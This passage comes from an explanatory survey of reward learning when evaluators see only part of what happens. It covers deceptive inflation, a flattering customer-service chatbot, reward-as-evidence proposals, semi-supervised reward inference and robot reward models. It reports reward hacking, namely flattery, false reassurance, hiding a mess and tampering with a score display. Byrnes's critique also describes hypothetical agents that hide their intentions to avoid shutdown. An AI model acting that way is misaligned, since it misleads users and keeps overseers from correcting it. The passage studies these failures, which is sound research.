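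### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues classify such failures by the evaluator's mistakes. For each attempt, the overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. They then compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy:

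- $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference policy.
- $\pi$ shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference policy.

Deceptive inflation requires only that the agent systematically produce false beliefs because they raise its score, even if it has no intention to deceive. In overjustification, the evaluator's beliefs become more accurate in one respect, but the agent gives up too much to achieve this. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an advisor reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

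For the thumbs-up example, let $G$ be 1 if the chatbot helped the user and 0 if it didn't. To two decimals, the figures are:

| | Lab policy | Flattering policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users helped, $J$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| How good it looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$ | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average overestimation, $\bar E^+$ | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Average underestimation, $\bar E^-$ | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The lab policy's average was correct because its two errors cancel out. The flattering policy shows deceptive inflation because it raises both overestimation and $J_{\text{obs}}$. It also meets the definition of overjustification, since helped users who would have left without pressing the button now press it, so the company underrates fewer of them.

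The main theorem in Lang and colleagues assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ that does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The result follows from the definitions. Since $G_{\text{obs}}$ differs from $G$ by the overestimation error minus the underestimation error,

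$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

for any policy. Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must rise. That can happen only if $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar E^+$ is deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has risen too, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ is overjustification, because $J$ has fallen.

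The condition that $\pi^*$ must not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$ is needed because deceptive inflation is defined to require a rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$. If a truly optimal policy already maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, switching to another policy that maximizes it produces no rise. The thumbs-up example meets all the conditions if the button press counts as part of the state and the chatbot can follow only these two policies.

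The theorem has no consequences when the policy that looks best is also the best one, so it doesn't establish that training on partial observations always goes wrong. It describes the end point of training, with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. But it extends to direct preference optimization, which trains the agent on people's choices without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues also give examples where the incentive applies to events the agent can't control, so the agent learns to hide bad luck and to give up some reward to reveal good luck.

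### What knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs can fix

These failures arise because the training process treats the evaluator as if she saw everything. Training could correct for her beliefs if they were known. Suppose an evaluator at the company compares pairs of lab conversations and sees only whether each user pressed thumbs-up. She places value $h$ on a helped user and $u$ on an unhelped one. A conversation with a thumbs-up is worth about $0.90h+0.10u$ to her, and one without is worth about $0.37h+0.63u$. Her choices reveal the difference, $0.53(h-u)$, and dividing by 0.53 gives $h-u$.

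This correction fails if her belief is the same whatever she sees. An evaluator who knows that flattered users press the button whether or not they were helped puts the chance of help at 0.30 in both cases. The difference is then zero, so her choices contain no information about $h$ or $u$.

Lang and colleagues give a general condition. They write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf B$. The kernel of $\mathbf B$ is the set of changes to the return function that leave every expected return under those beliefs unchanged. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns rewards for individual states into returns for whole attempts, so that its image is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards can produce. The ambiguity that remains, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, is

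$$\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

If this set contains only zero, the evaluator's choices determine the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, several return functions fit all her choices equally well, and they may have different optimal policies.

Some ambiguity remains in the graphics example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. We can therefore infer from the evaluator's choices only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. If she thinks them equally likely, her choices fit values of 1 and 1 just as well as 11 for success with suppressed errors and −9 for success without. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors. In the silent log example, the beliefs alone would allow a further change to the returns, but no assignment of rewards to individual states could produce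 it, so no ambiguity remains.

The researchers tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Training that used the evaluator's true beliefs found the best policy in three versions, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that version.

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns depends on how informative the observations are. If a thumbs-up shifted the evaluator's belief by 0.05 instead of 0.53, recovering $h-u$ would mean multiplying by 20 instead of about 2, and any error in the data would grow by the same factor. Beliefs also differ from person to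 person, and no one holds beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only what people expect about the features that matter for the reward.

Chatbots face a more basic obstacle because they cannot see whether a user feels better. Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and only the evaluator lacks information. This fits the software agent, which can see that the installation failed and only needs to learn that people dislike failures. By recovering $h-u$ for a chatbot, the company learns how much its evaluator cares about helping users, which it probably knew already, but not which users the chatbot helped. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs therefore helps when the agent knows more than the evaluator, but here neither knows how the user feels.

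### The equivalent reward over observations

The thumbs-up estimator uses only the button press. An estimator that also used what the chatbot said to get that press could distinguish flattery from help. This idea underlies the claim by Amodei and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that an equivalent reward over actions and observations always exists but is often too complicated to use.

The construction replaces the hidden state with the agent's belief state, in which $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ at step $t$. The new reward is the expected value of the true one under that belief:

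$$\rho(b_t,a_t)=\sum_s b_t(s)\,R(s,a_t)$$

Let $\rho$ be the expected value of the true reward $R$ given the observed history. Averaged over all possible histories, $\rho$ equals the average of $R$. Every policy therefore has the same expected total under $\rho$ as under $R$, so an agent that maximizes $\rho$ also maximizes $R$ in expectation, even though nobody observes $R$.

This kind of reward removes the incentive for the tricks described so far. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes gains no evidence that the floor is clean, so its reward doesn't improve. After a flattering reply, the correct probability that the chatbot helped is 0.30 with or without a thumbs-up, so flattery scores 0.30. Similarly, Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the human evaluator knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about the agent's environment.

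However, this reward can depend on events far back in the history. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer in its second message that she will pay no late fee, her "fine, thanks" seven messages later is weaker evidence that the chatbot helped her. With 1,000 possible replies at each of ten turns, the chatbot can produce $10^{30}$ different sequences of replies, not counting what the customer writes.

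Better computers and approximations might reduce that difficulty, but computing $b_t$ also requires knowing how often helped and unhelped users give each reaction to each kind of reply. As in the earlier "thanks" example, a company can learn those rates only from the ground truth it lacks.

### The reward button as evidence

Christiano's 2016 essay instead proposes that the agent treat presses of the reward button as evidence about the ground truth, an expensive measurement that the company takes for only a few conversations, rather than as the definition of success. The agent may still learn mostly from button presses, but it aims to do well on the measurement.

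The three ways of using the button lead to different scores:

| What the thumbs-up means to the agent | Lab policy | Flattering policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success itself | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Evidence, at the rates measured in the lab | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Evidence, at rates the company measures again for each policy | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The lab estimator already treats the button as evidence, but it overestimates how often the flattering chatbot helps. The company therefore also has to keep checking how strongly a press indicates that the chatbot helped, as the policy changes. A few checks can be enough when the deception is large. Among 50 randomly chosen users of the flattering chatbot, the lab estimator predicts that it helped about 44, but accurate interviews would find about 15.

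Amodei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that hides a mess under the rug. Hiding the mess earns reward if the reward is based on the user's reaction. But if the reward is based on a later, thorough inspection, hiding the mess only makes the user's reaction a worse predictor of the inspection's result, so the robot gains nothing. They suggest that such an agent would have a reason to communicate openly, because it benefits from early, easily obtained evidence about how people will eventually judge its work.

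A simple proposed test uses Atari games. The agent sees its real reward only a few times and otherwise has to rely on the score shown on the screen, which it can alter without changing the real score. An agent that treats the displayed score as evidence of the real one should leave the display alone.

The remedy works only if the agent cannot tell which conversations the company will check. If the company picks them at random afterwards, flattery lowers the expected result in every conversation. If the company interviews only volunteers and the chatbot can recognize them, the chatbot can score well on both the interviews and the button by helping volunteers and flattering everyone else.

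### When the influenced person supplies the ground truth

Inspecting a floor shows whether it is clean, even if the robot has influenced the user's opinion. An interview about the user's feelings is less independent, because the chatbot has already talked to the person being interviewed and may have influenced their answers.

Suppose that, of the users the flattering chatbot didn't help, 80% tell the interviewer that it did, and everyone else answers accurately. The share of users recorded as helped would then be $0.30+0.70\times0.80=0.86$. This is close to the estimator's 0.88 and well above the lab policy's 0.70, so the interviews would appear to confirm the estimator's result. More interviews wouldn't remove this bias. Assigning users to the two chatbots at random wouldn't either, because the comparison would correctly measure the effect of flattery on what people say, rather than on whether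 they were helped.

Such an answer can be a poor reward signal for different reasons. A customer with an unpaid bill may say she is no longer worried when she still is, out of politeness or because she has come to like the chatbot. She may also have stopped worrying because the chatbot falsely told her that the bill was settled. Her report is then true, but the reward function is at fault, since the company wanted her to stop worrying because the bill was under control.

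False reassurance is easier to detect than a customer's false report of her own feelings, because the company can check the claim behind it against its records. An interviewer could tell the customer the true state of her account before asking how she feels. To detect a false report of feelings, the company could wait longer, use an interviewer with no connection to the chatbot, or compare her answers with what she does later. Each of these methods gives the company another proxy signal, though perhaps one that is harder for the chatbot to influence.

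Lang and colleagues' theory leaves this problem out. They assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. As they note, this excludes an AI asset manager that falsely assures its client that the investments are growing. They also assume that the evaluator has no changing internal state. They contrast this with a model by Kausik and colleagues (2024), in which a person's choices depend on an unobserved state that changes over time, much as an emotion does. A full theory of the chatbot's problem would have to include the effects of the chatbot's replies on the user's feelings, beliefs and willingness to report them.

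Christiano's remedy therefore depends on how independent its ground truth is. It works for the cup and the floor, and for the part of a customer's worry that depends on facts about her bill. For the feeling itself, the remedy replaces an easily influenced report with one that is probably harder to influence. That is useful if the company can show that the new report is harder to influence.

### Rewards grounded in experience

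In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the full version of the proposal described earlier, in which "grounded" rewards come from measurements and from people's reports of what happened to them. They object to ordinary human feedback because experts judge an action before anyone has seen its results, which prevents the agent from discovering strategies the experts underrate.

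Asking people about results is an improvement over rating transcripts. In one of their examples, someone who has eaten a cake knows something that an expert reading the recipe doesn't. This is a reason for the energy company to ask the customer a week later rather than ask a stranger to judge the conversation.

In the proposal, a neural network also steers the agent by computing a reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps. She occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, with measured signals at the lower level and user feedback as the goal at the top. They argue that a small amount of human data could then support a large amount of learning without supervision.

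The structure resembles Christiano's, since rare human feedback corrects frequent, easily collected signals. But when the top-level goal is the user's satisfaction, her report again defines success. If the agent makes her run until she is exhausted, she will complain and the network will adjust, but if a chatbot flatters her, she is satisfied and the network has nothing to correct. Silver and Sutton list "likes" and "pleasure/pain" among the available signals alongside cost and energy consumption, although only the person can report pleasure, whereas a meter can read energy consumption. They expect agents to notice signs of human distress and adapt, and people to correct bad reward functions gradually by trial and error, but they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

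In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, says he thinks that rewarding an agent for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps would fail. The agent could score well by forcing her to exercise without end and preventing her from switching it off. It could also drug her to lengthen her sleep or, if a wearable tracker counts her steps, attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A more accurate tracker would prevent the use of the paint shaker, which corrupts the measurement, but not the forced exercise, which produces real steps that nobody wanted.

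Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such behavior today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. He argues that this will stop working once an agent plans well enough to see the developers' intervention as an obstacle and work around it, for example by hiding its intentions until nobody can stop it. He also doubts that the upper level of the proposal helps, because if every available combination of measured signals rewards dangerous behavior in a powerful agent, a better way of choosing among them still selects a dangerous one. He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread this part.

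The strength of his argument depends on how capable the agent is, because imprisoning a user takes abilities that a customer service chatbot doesn't have. Developers also have commercial reasons to remove reward hacking, since an agent that fakes its results is less useful. Silver and Sutton could reply that these corrections will keep pace with the agent's abilities. Byrnes and Sutton exchanged posts on X in April 2025. Sutton's later public remarks were more general. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference that September that certain people and organizations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. This claim about motives doesn't answer the technical objection.

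A separate criticism concerns how much information a reward carries. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 essay, agrees that agents need signals based on what actually happened, but argues that focusing on reward neglects what people learn from one another through language. Language can also convey more about hidden feelings than a score does. A customer who writes "you were kind, but I still can't pay" separates how the chatbot made her feel from whether it solved her problem. Converting her sentence into a single number, such as a satisfaction score of three out of five, would lose that distinction.

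When rewards depend on users' emotions, correction can fail long before an agent is able to resist its developers. Gradual correction through user feedback requires someone to notice that something is wrong, and a customer whom the chatbot has falsely reassured does not know there is a problem until the next bill arrives.

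## Experiments that train with rewards in few settings and test in many

A simulator can record whether a simulated robot succeeded in every setting, whereas an energy company may never find out that its chatbot falsely reassured a customer. Researchers using a simulator can therefore hide the reward from the agent in most settings and still use it to grade the agent afterwards. Finn and colleagues did this in 2016 to test semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), which they believed was the first practical algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

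### How S3G infers a reward

The algorithm runs as follows, repeating steps 3 to 5 many times:

1. Train a policy $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ by ordinary reinforcement learning in the labeled settings.
2. Run $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ in those settings and keep the recorded runs as demonstrations.
3. Run another policy, $\pi_\theta$, in the unlabeled settings and record its runs.
4. Adjust a reward model $\tilde R_\phi$ so that the demonstrations become more probable under it.
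5. Improve $\pi_\theta$ in the unlabeled settings, using $\tilde R_\phi$ as the reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from behavior. A human expert usually supplies the behavior, but S3G uses the agent's own earlier runs. The energy company could train a chatbot on volunteers it interviews, save transcripts of the trained chatbot's conversations, and then look for a reward under which those transcripts score well. S3G uses the real rewards only in step 1, and then trains the reward model on the runs without any reward values.

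Step 4 needs a rule that links rewards to probabilities. Let $\tau$ be one run, or trajectory, and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. S3G assumes that the demonstrations follow

$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)),\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau'))$$

so a run worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A policy behaves this way if it maximizes its expected reward plus its entropy $\mathcal H$, a measure of how random its behavior is. Finn and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the entropy, which can't be right if $\mathcal H$ has its usual meaning. When actions have predictable results, any distribution $p$ over runs satisfies

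$$\mathbb{E}_p[R(\tau)]+\mathcal H(p)=\log Z-D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{R}\right)$$

The last term measures how far $p$ is from the assumed distribution and is zero only when the two match, so maximizing the left side produces that distribution. With a minus sign, an agent facing two equally good routes would do best by always taking the same one. Yet Finn and colleagues write that their objective encourages random actions when the options have roughly equal value. They want this because diverse demonstrations are better evidence about the reward.

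The reward model is fitted by raising the average log probability of the $N$ demonstrations:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde R_\phi(\tau_i)-\log Z$$

The first term rewards the model for scoring the demonstrations highly, and the second penalizes it for scoring everything highly. But $Z$ is a sum over every possible run, which is far too many to list. S3G estimates it by importance sampling, from $M$ recorded runs:

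$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability of run $\tau_j$ under the policy that produced it. Dividing by $q$ corrects for a policy producing some runs more often than others.

Suppose there are only four possible runs, with $\exp(\tilde R_\phi)$ equal to 8, 4, 2 and 2, so that $Z=16$. A policy that picks among them evenly gives estimates of 32, 16, 8 and 8, which average 16 but vary a lot. A policy that picks them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 gives 16 every time. The best policy for estimating $Z$ therefore picks runs with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde R_\phi)$, and step 5 trains $\pi_\theta$ to do this. Early in training, $\pi_\theta$ has produced few runs and the estimate is noisy, so S3G adds the demonstrations to the sample.

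If $\pi_\theta$ repeatedly hits a wall in the unlabeled settings, those runs are included in the estimate of $Z$, and the next update lowers their score relative to the demonstrations. The policy then learns to avoid the wall. In theory, the process ends when $\pi_\theta$ performs as well as the demonstrations, so S3G transfers a skill to new settings but isn't designed to improve it.

The reward model compares demonstrations from labeled settings with new runs from unlabeled ones, so it may learn to recognize the setting instead of the behavior. For example, if the volunteers' invented debts are all round numbers, the model could score the demonstrations highly just by favoring round numbers.

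### Four simulated tasks

In the obstacle task, a point-shaped robot has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The wall is 0.2 units high in the labeled setting and 0.5 in the unlabeled one, and the robot's observations don't include the height. In the two-link reacher task, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The heaviest arm in the unlabeled settings is 100 times heavier than the heaviest in the labeled ones. In the vision version of that task, the targets cover a wider area in the unlabeled settings, and the agent gets a small image instead of the target's coordinates. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has to jump a wall at a tenth of normal gravity. The wall is 0.2 meters high in the labeled setting and 0.5 meters in the unlabeled one.

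Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three other methods. One trains a policy in the labeled settings and simply uses it everywhere. Reward regression fits a neural network to the rewards seen in the labeled settings and then trains a policy in the unlabeled settings on the network's predictions. The oracle sees the true reward everywhere. These are the success rates over a range of conditions that includes both kinds of setting:

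| Task | Labeled settings only | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link reacher | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reacher with vision | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the labeled-only policy by 14 points on the obstacle task and by 23 on each of the other tasks. This is fairly good evidence that experience without rewards can help an agent generalize, at least in simulated control tasks.

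Reward regression did worse than the labeled-only policy on two tasks, so training on predicted rewards can be worse than not training further. The regression network learns only from states in the labeled settings and may be wrong about the states an agent reaches when the wall is higher. S3G, by contrast, keeps refitting its reward model on runs from the unlabeled settings. On the half-cheetah, however, the gap between the two methods is only 6 points, and Finn and colleagues claim an advantage over regression only for the other three tasks. They averaged the obstacle, two-link reacher and half-cheetah results over only three training runs, each with a different random seed, so small gaps are weak evidence.

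### Beating an agent that knows the true reward

The oracle's 36% on the obstacle task is the most surprising result in the table. The oracle was trained with the true reward in every setting, yet it did worse than a policy that was never trained on the higher wall.

An agent can have the true reward and still fail to learn the task. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and the robot is one meter from the goal with the wall in between. Going around the wall first takes the robot further away, perhaps to 1.2 meters, which lowers the reward. An agent with limited practice may stay pressed against the wall and never discover the detour. S3G infers its reward from runs that got around a lower wall, so its reward model can give credit for steps along the detour, which is called shaping. Finn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the true reward isn't always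 the best one to learn from when an agent has limited data, computing power or network capacity. The poor result for reward regression on the same task fits this explanation, since a model that copies the true reward also penalizes the start of the detour.

S3G's advantage over the oracle may also have come partly from more practice. On the two-link reacher, S3G used 200 labeled and 900 unlabeled runs, while the oracle used 300. On the obstacle task, S3G used 550 runs in total and the oracle used 250. The paper doesn't include an oracle with as many runs as S3G, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from shaping.

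The success rates measure how good the policies were, not how accurate the inferred rewards were. A reward that gives credit for a detour is useful because it differs from the true reward. This difference does no harm in a simulator, which separately checks whether the robot reached the goal. A company that inferred a reward for its chatbot would have no such check when ordinary customers used it.

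### What the reward model can't see

The emotional reward, which Finn and colleagues did not test, is harder because the user's emotions are hidden from the agent, and more training wouldn't fix that. In the simulated tasks, the agent could observe what it needed to judge success. Its observations included its own position, and in the vision task the image showed the target.

A reward model must give the same score to two runs that look the same. Suppose that half the customers who write "fine, thanks" after a refused payment plan are relieved, with a true reward of 1, and the other half have given up, with a true reward of 0. If nothing else in the transcripts distinguishes the two groups, the best prediction is 0.5 for everyone, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. A million unlabeled transcripts would show how often customers write "fine, thanks", but not which of them were relieved.

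S3G also assumes that every setting shares one reward function. For example, reaching a target counts as success whatever the arm weighs. A brisk reply, however, may reassure one customer and offend another. The designer can keep a single reward function by including each customer's temperament in the state, but the chatbot can't observe temperament either.

### Fewer labels in the same settings

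Other researchers reduced the number of labels without confining them to particular settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and trained a reward model on their choices. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues gave a real robot arm example images of a finished task and let it occasionally ask a person whether it had succeeded. The arm learned to drape cloth and place books in one to four hours of practice.

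In both cases, people kept answering questions about the agent's current behavior. This helps keep the reward model up to date, but someone has to be available wherever the agent learns, and S3G was built for settings where no one is available.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained agents entirely from recordings, with no practice. They used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as stacking a toy banana or putting an object in a box. They trained the reward model on frame-by-frame labels for only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task, and treated every frame of the unlabeled episodes as a failure. Some of the unlabeled episodes were in fact successful, but the resulting policies still performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. When they trained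 the reward model without the unlabeled episodes, the policies usually performed much worse, even with eight times as many labels.

Konyushkova and colleagues used more labels than those figures include. They labeled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose among versions of their reward model, so the task with 16 training labels used 117 in total. Their result also depends on the learning algorithm. The one they chose partly imitates the recorded actions, which probably protects it from mistakes in the reward. Another algorithm, trained on one of the same learned rewards, produced no useful policy.

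The labeled episodes came from the same robot and recordings as the unlabeled ones, so the experiment shows that a few labels can help a lot in a familiar setting. Adapting to a new setting is harder.

### A reward that generalizes to a cactus

Monitored decision processes, in which a separate process controls when the agent sees its reward, allow a more direct test. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. They used neural networks because a table for one version of the problem would need more than $10^{18}$ entries.

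In that version, the robot can monitor its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a learned reward model soon stopped monitoring because it could predict the reward itself. A robot that recorded every unseen reward as 0 monitored at every step, since watering a dry plant appeared to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it.

They then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. In theory, this problem is unsolvable, because what the robot sees on the left is consistent with watering being harmful on the right. The robot nevertheless learned to water plants properly on both sides and earned similar rewards in each. They used reward regression, which did badly in two of the S3G tasks. It probably worked here because the robot sees its surroundings from its own position, so a dry plant on the right looks almost exactly like one on the left.

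The next test put four cacti in the right half, where the robot never sees a reward. The robot loses 1 point for watering a cactus. The cacti had a different code from ordinary plants in the robot's observations, so the network could distinguish them, but nothing in its training showed that the difference mattered. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization. An energy company would face the same problem if all its volunteers enjoyed cheerful replies but its customers included people who had just lost a job.

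To address this, they train 500 reward models from different random starting points and plan for the more pessimistic ones. The method, called $k$-of-$N$, draws $N$ of the models and improves the policy's average result under the $k$ models where it does worst. Suppose nine of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering a strange plant and one predicts −1. The average is 0.8 across all ten models and 0.6 across the worst five, so a robot using either average would water the plant, while a robot using only the worst model would leave it alone.

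The researchers tested this in a garden with cacti on both sides and unfamiliar plants on the right. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type, whose code was the exact opposite of a cactus's, about four times per episode on average, though runs varied widely (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.0). It hardly ever watered the other unfamiliar types. The researchers suspect that the network treated the opposite-code type as a "super-plant". Planning for the worst of ten models cut the watering of this type by about four-fifths, while the robot watered ordinary plants slightly more than before.

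This garden was probably easier than the earlier one, because the robot had already learned on the left that some plants shouldn't be watered. Planning for the worst of the 500 models also helps only where the models disagree. If all of them had learned from volunteers that "thanks" means relief, they would all judge a merely polite customer to be relieved, and planning for the worst of them would change nothing. Finally, a robot can be cautious by leaving a plant dry, but a chatbot has to give a worried customer some answer.

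### Planning with a lower bound on the reward

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to logged data. They estimate the reward for each state and action, subtract a margin for uncertainty, and train on the result:

$$\hat R_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-z\,\Delta(s,a)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the standard error of the estimate and $z$ sets how cautious the agent is. With $z=1.96$, a reply with an estimated reward of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.02 scores 0.66. A reply with an estimate of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.10 scores 0.55, so the agent chooses the first reply because its estimate is more certain.

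The unlabeled data helps shrink the margin of error. Zhu and colleagues first fit a flexible model to the few labeled examples. They then fit one simple model to the flexible model's predictions on the many unlabeled examples and another to its errors on the labeled ones, and add the two simple models together. If the flexible model predicts well, its errors are small, which leaves little uncertainty.

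The method is "semi-pessimistic" because the agent is cautious about rewards but not about what its actions lead to. That is reasonable if the unlabeled data shows the consequences of nearly everything the agent might do. The theory requires the labeled and unlabeled data together to cover what any policy would do, but the labeled data only has to cover what the best policy would do. The energy company's labeled data fails even this weaker requirement if the best policy sometimes refuses a payment plan and no refused customer gives an interview.

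Zhu and colleagues tried the method on a Parkinson's disease treatment in which implanted electrodes stimulate the brain. The device records brain signals every second, but a score for how slowly the patient moves arrives only every two minutes. The agent chooses between a stronger and a weaker current. The researchers fitted models to one volunteer's recordings and used them to simulate a session of five hours and twenty minutes, with 160 labeled and 19,200 unlabeled observations.

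Zhu and colleagues' method earned an average total reward of −1,124 over 200 repetitions, where closer to zero is better. Learning from the labeled data alone gave −1,198. Filling in the missing rewards with ordinary predictions gave −1,166, and filling them in with the lowest estimated reward gave −1,205. Some pessimism about the missing rewards therefore helped, but assuming the lowest estimate for all of them gave a worse result than ignoring the unlabeled data.

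This is the only experiment in this group that concerns the state of a person's body, but it avoids the difficulties of an emotional reward. The slowness score comes from a measurement and is available throughout the session, not only in a laboratory. The model that simulates the reward uses only the recorded signals and the current, so nothing unrecorded can affect the reward systematically. A real patient, however, may move slowly because he slept badly, which the electrodes might not pick up.

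### General-purpose reward models for robots

S3G learned a new reward for every task. Some roboticists now train one large reward model on videos of many robots and hope it will work in new places. Reward models with narrower training often fail when the scene changes. In a test from *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward model that hadn't been trained on a new scene gave meaningless scores there, even for a successful run. A reward computed from the simulator's physical state still worked, as did one based on a world model, a network trained on large amounts of data to predict what happens next.

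*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) attributes such failures to accidental patterns in the training data. For example, a robot that has only seen people move a red mug away from a laptop may learn to keep red things away from laptops, when the people wanted to avoid spills. The system uses a language model to infer people's intention by comparing behavior they preferred with behavior they didn't. It then treats a new situation as equivalent to an old one if the same intention applies. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, it did better than methods based on how things look or what they are called.

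*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 models that take in both video and text can judge a real robot's work. Each model watched a video, read the instruction and scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The most accurate was the larger of two models the team had trained itself, which was off by 0.67 points on average, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Errors varied widely between settings. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on one set of robot videos and by 1.37 on another, and the team's best model was off by 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

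Most robot recordings show successes, so the team had to create examples of failure. They cut videos short or paired them with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Without these added failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. People checked every test example by watching the video. This method would be much harder to use for the chatbot, because a person reading a transcript paired with the wrong instruction still can't see whether the customer was relieved.

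Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that their reward model had never seen, with 20 trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward was useful in these new settings, although the person's was better. The difference on the drawer task was only two trials out of 20, so it could easily be chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for this kind of physical reasoning, hardly helped with the monkey.

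Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robometer* that scoring progress alone wastes most of the available failures, because it is hard to say how far a failed attempt got but much easier to say that a success was better. Their model therefore learns from comparisons between pairs of videos as well as from progress scores, using more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions, showing six kinds of body (counting human hands as one), three of which were missing from the training data. When ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, the model put roughly 82% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties, compared with about 75% for the smaller RoboReward model.

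The difference was larger when robots trained on the scores. On a simple task, a real arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training on Robometer's rewards, and to 55% with RoboReward's. On a task with two stages, training with Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. Liang and colleagues were testing their own model against a rival, again with 20 trials each. They found that RoboReward did worse because it often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. A high score also ended the attempt, so the arm stopped there and the training reinforced the mistake.

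## Studies of how well emotions can be measured

Researchers who study emotion compare a person's face, voice or pulse with another sign of what she felt, usually her own account. They can't check their measurements by watching a video, as people did for the robot reward models, so their results are only as accurate as that account.

### Faces and voices

Technology companies have sold software that they say can read emotions from faces. Microsoft, for example, said on its website that emotions such as anger and happiness have the same facial expressions in every culture. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the evidence for this belief by reviewing research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

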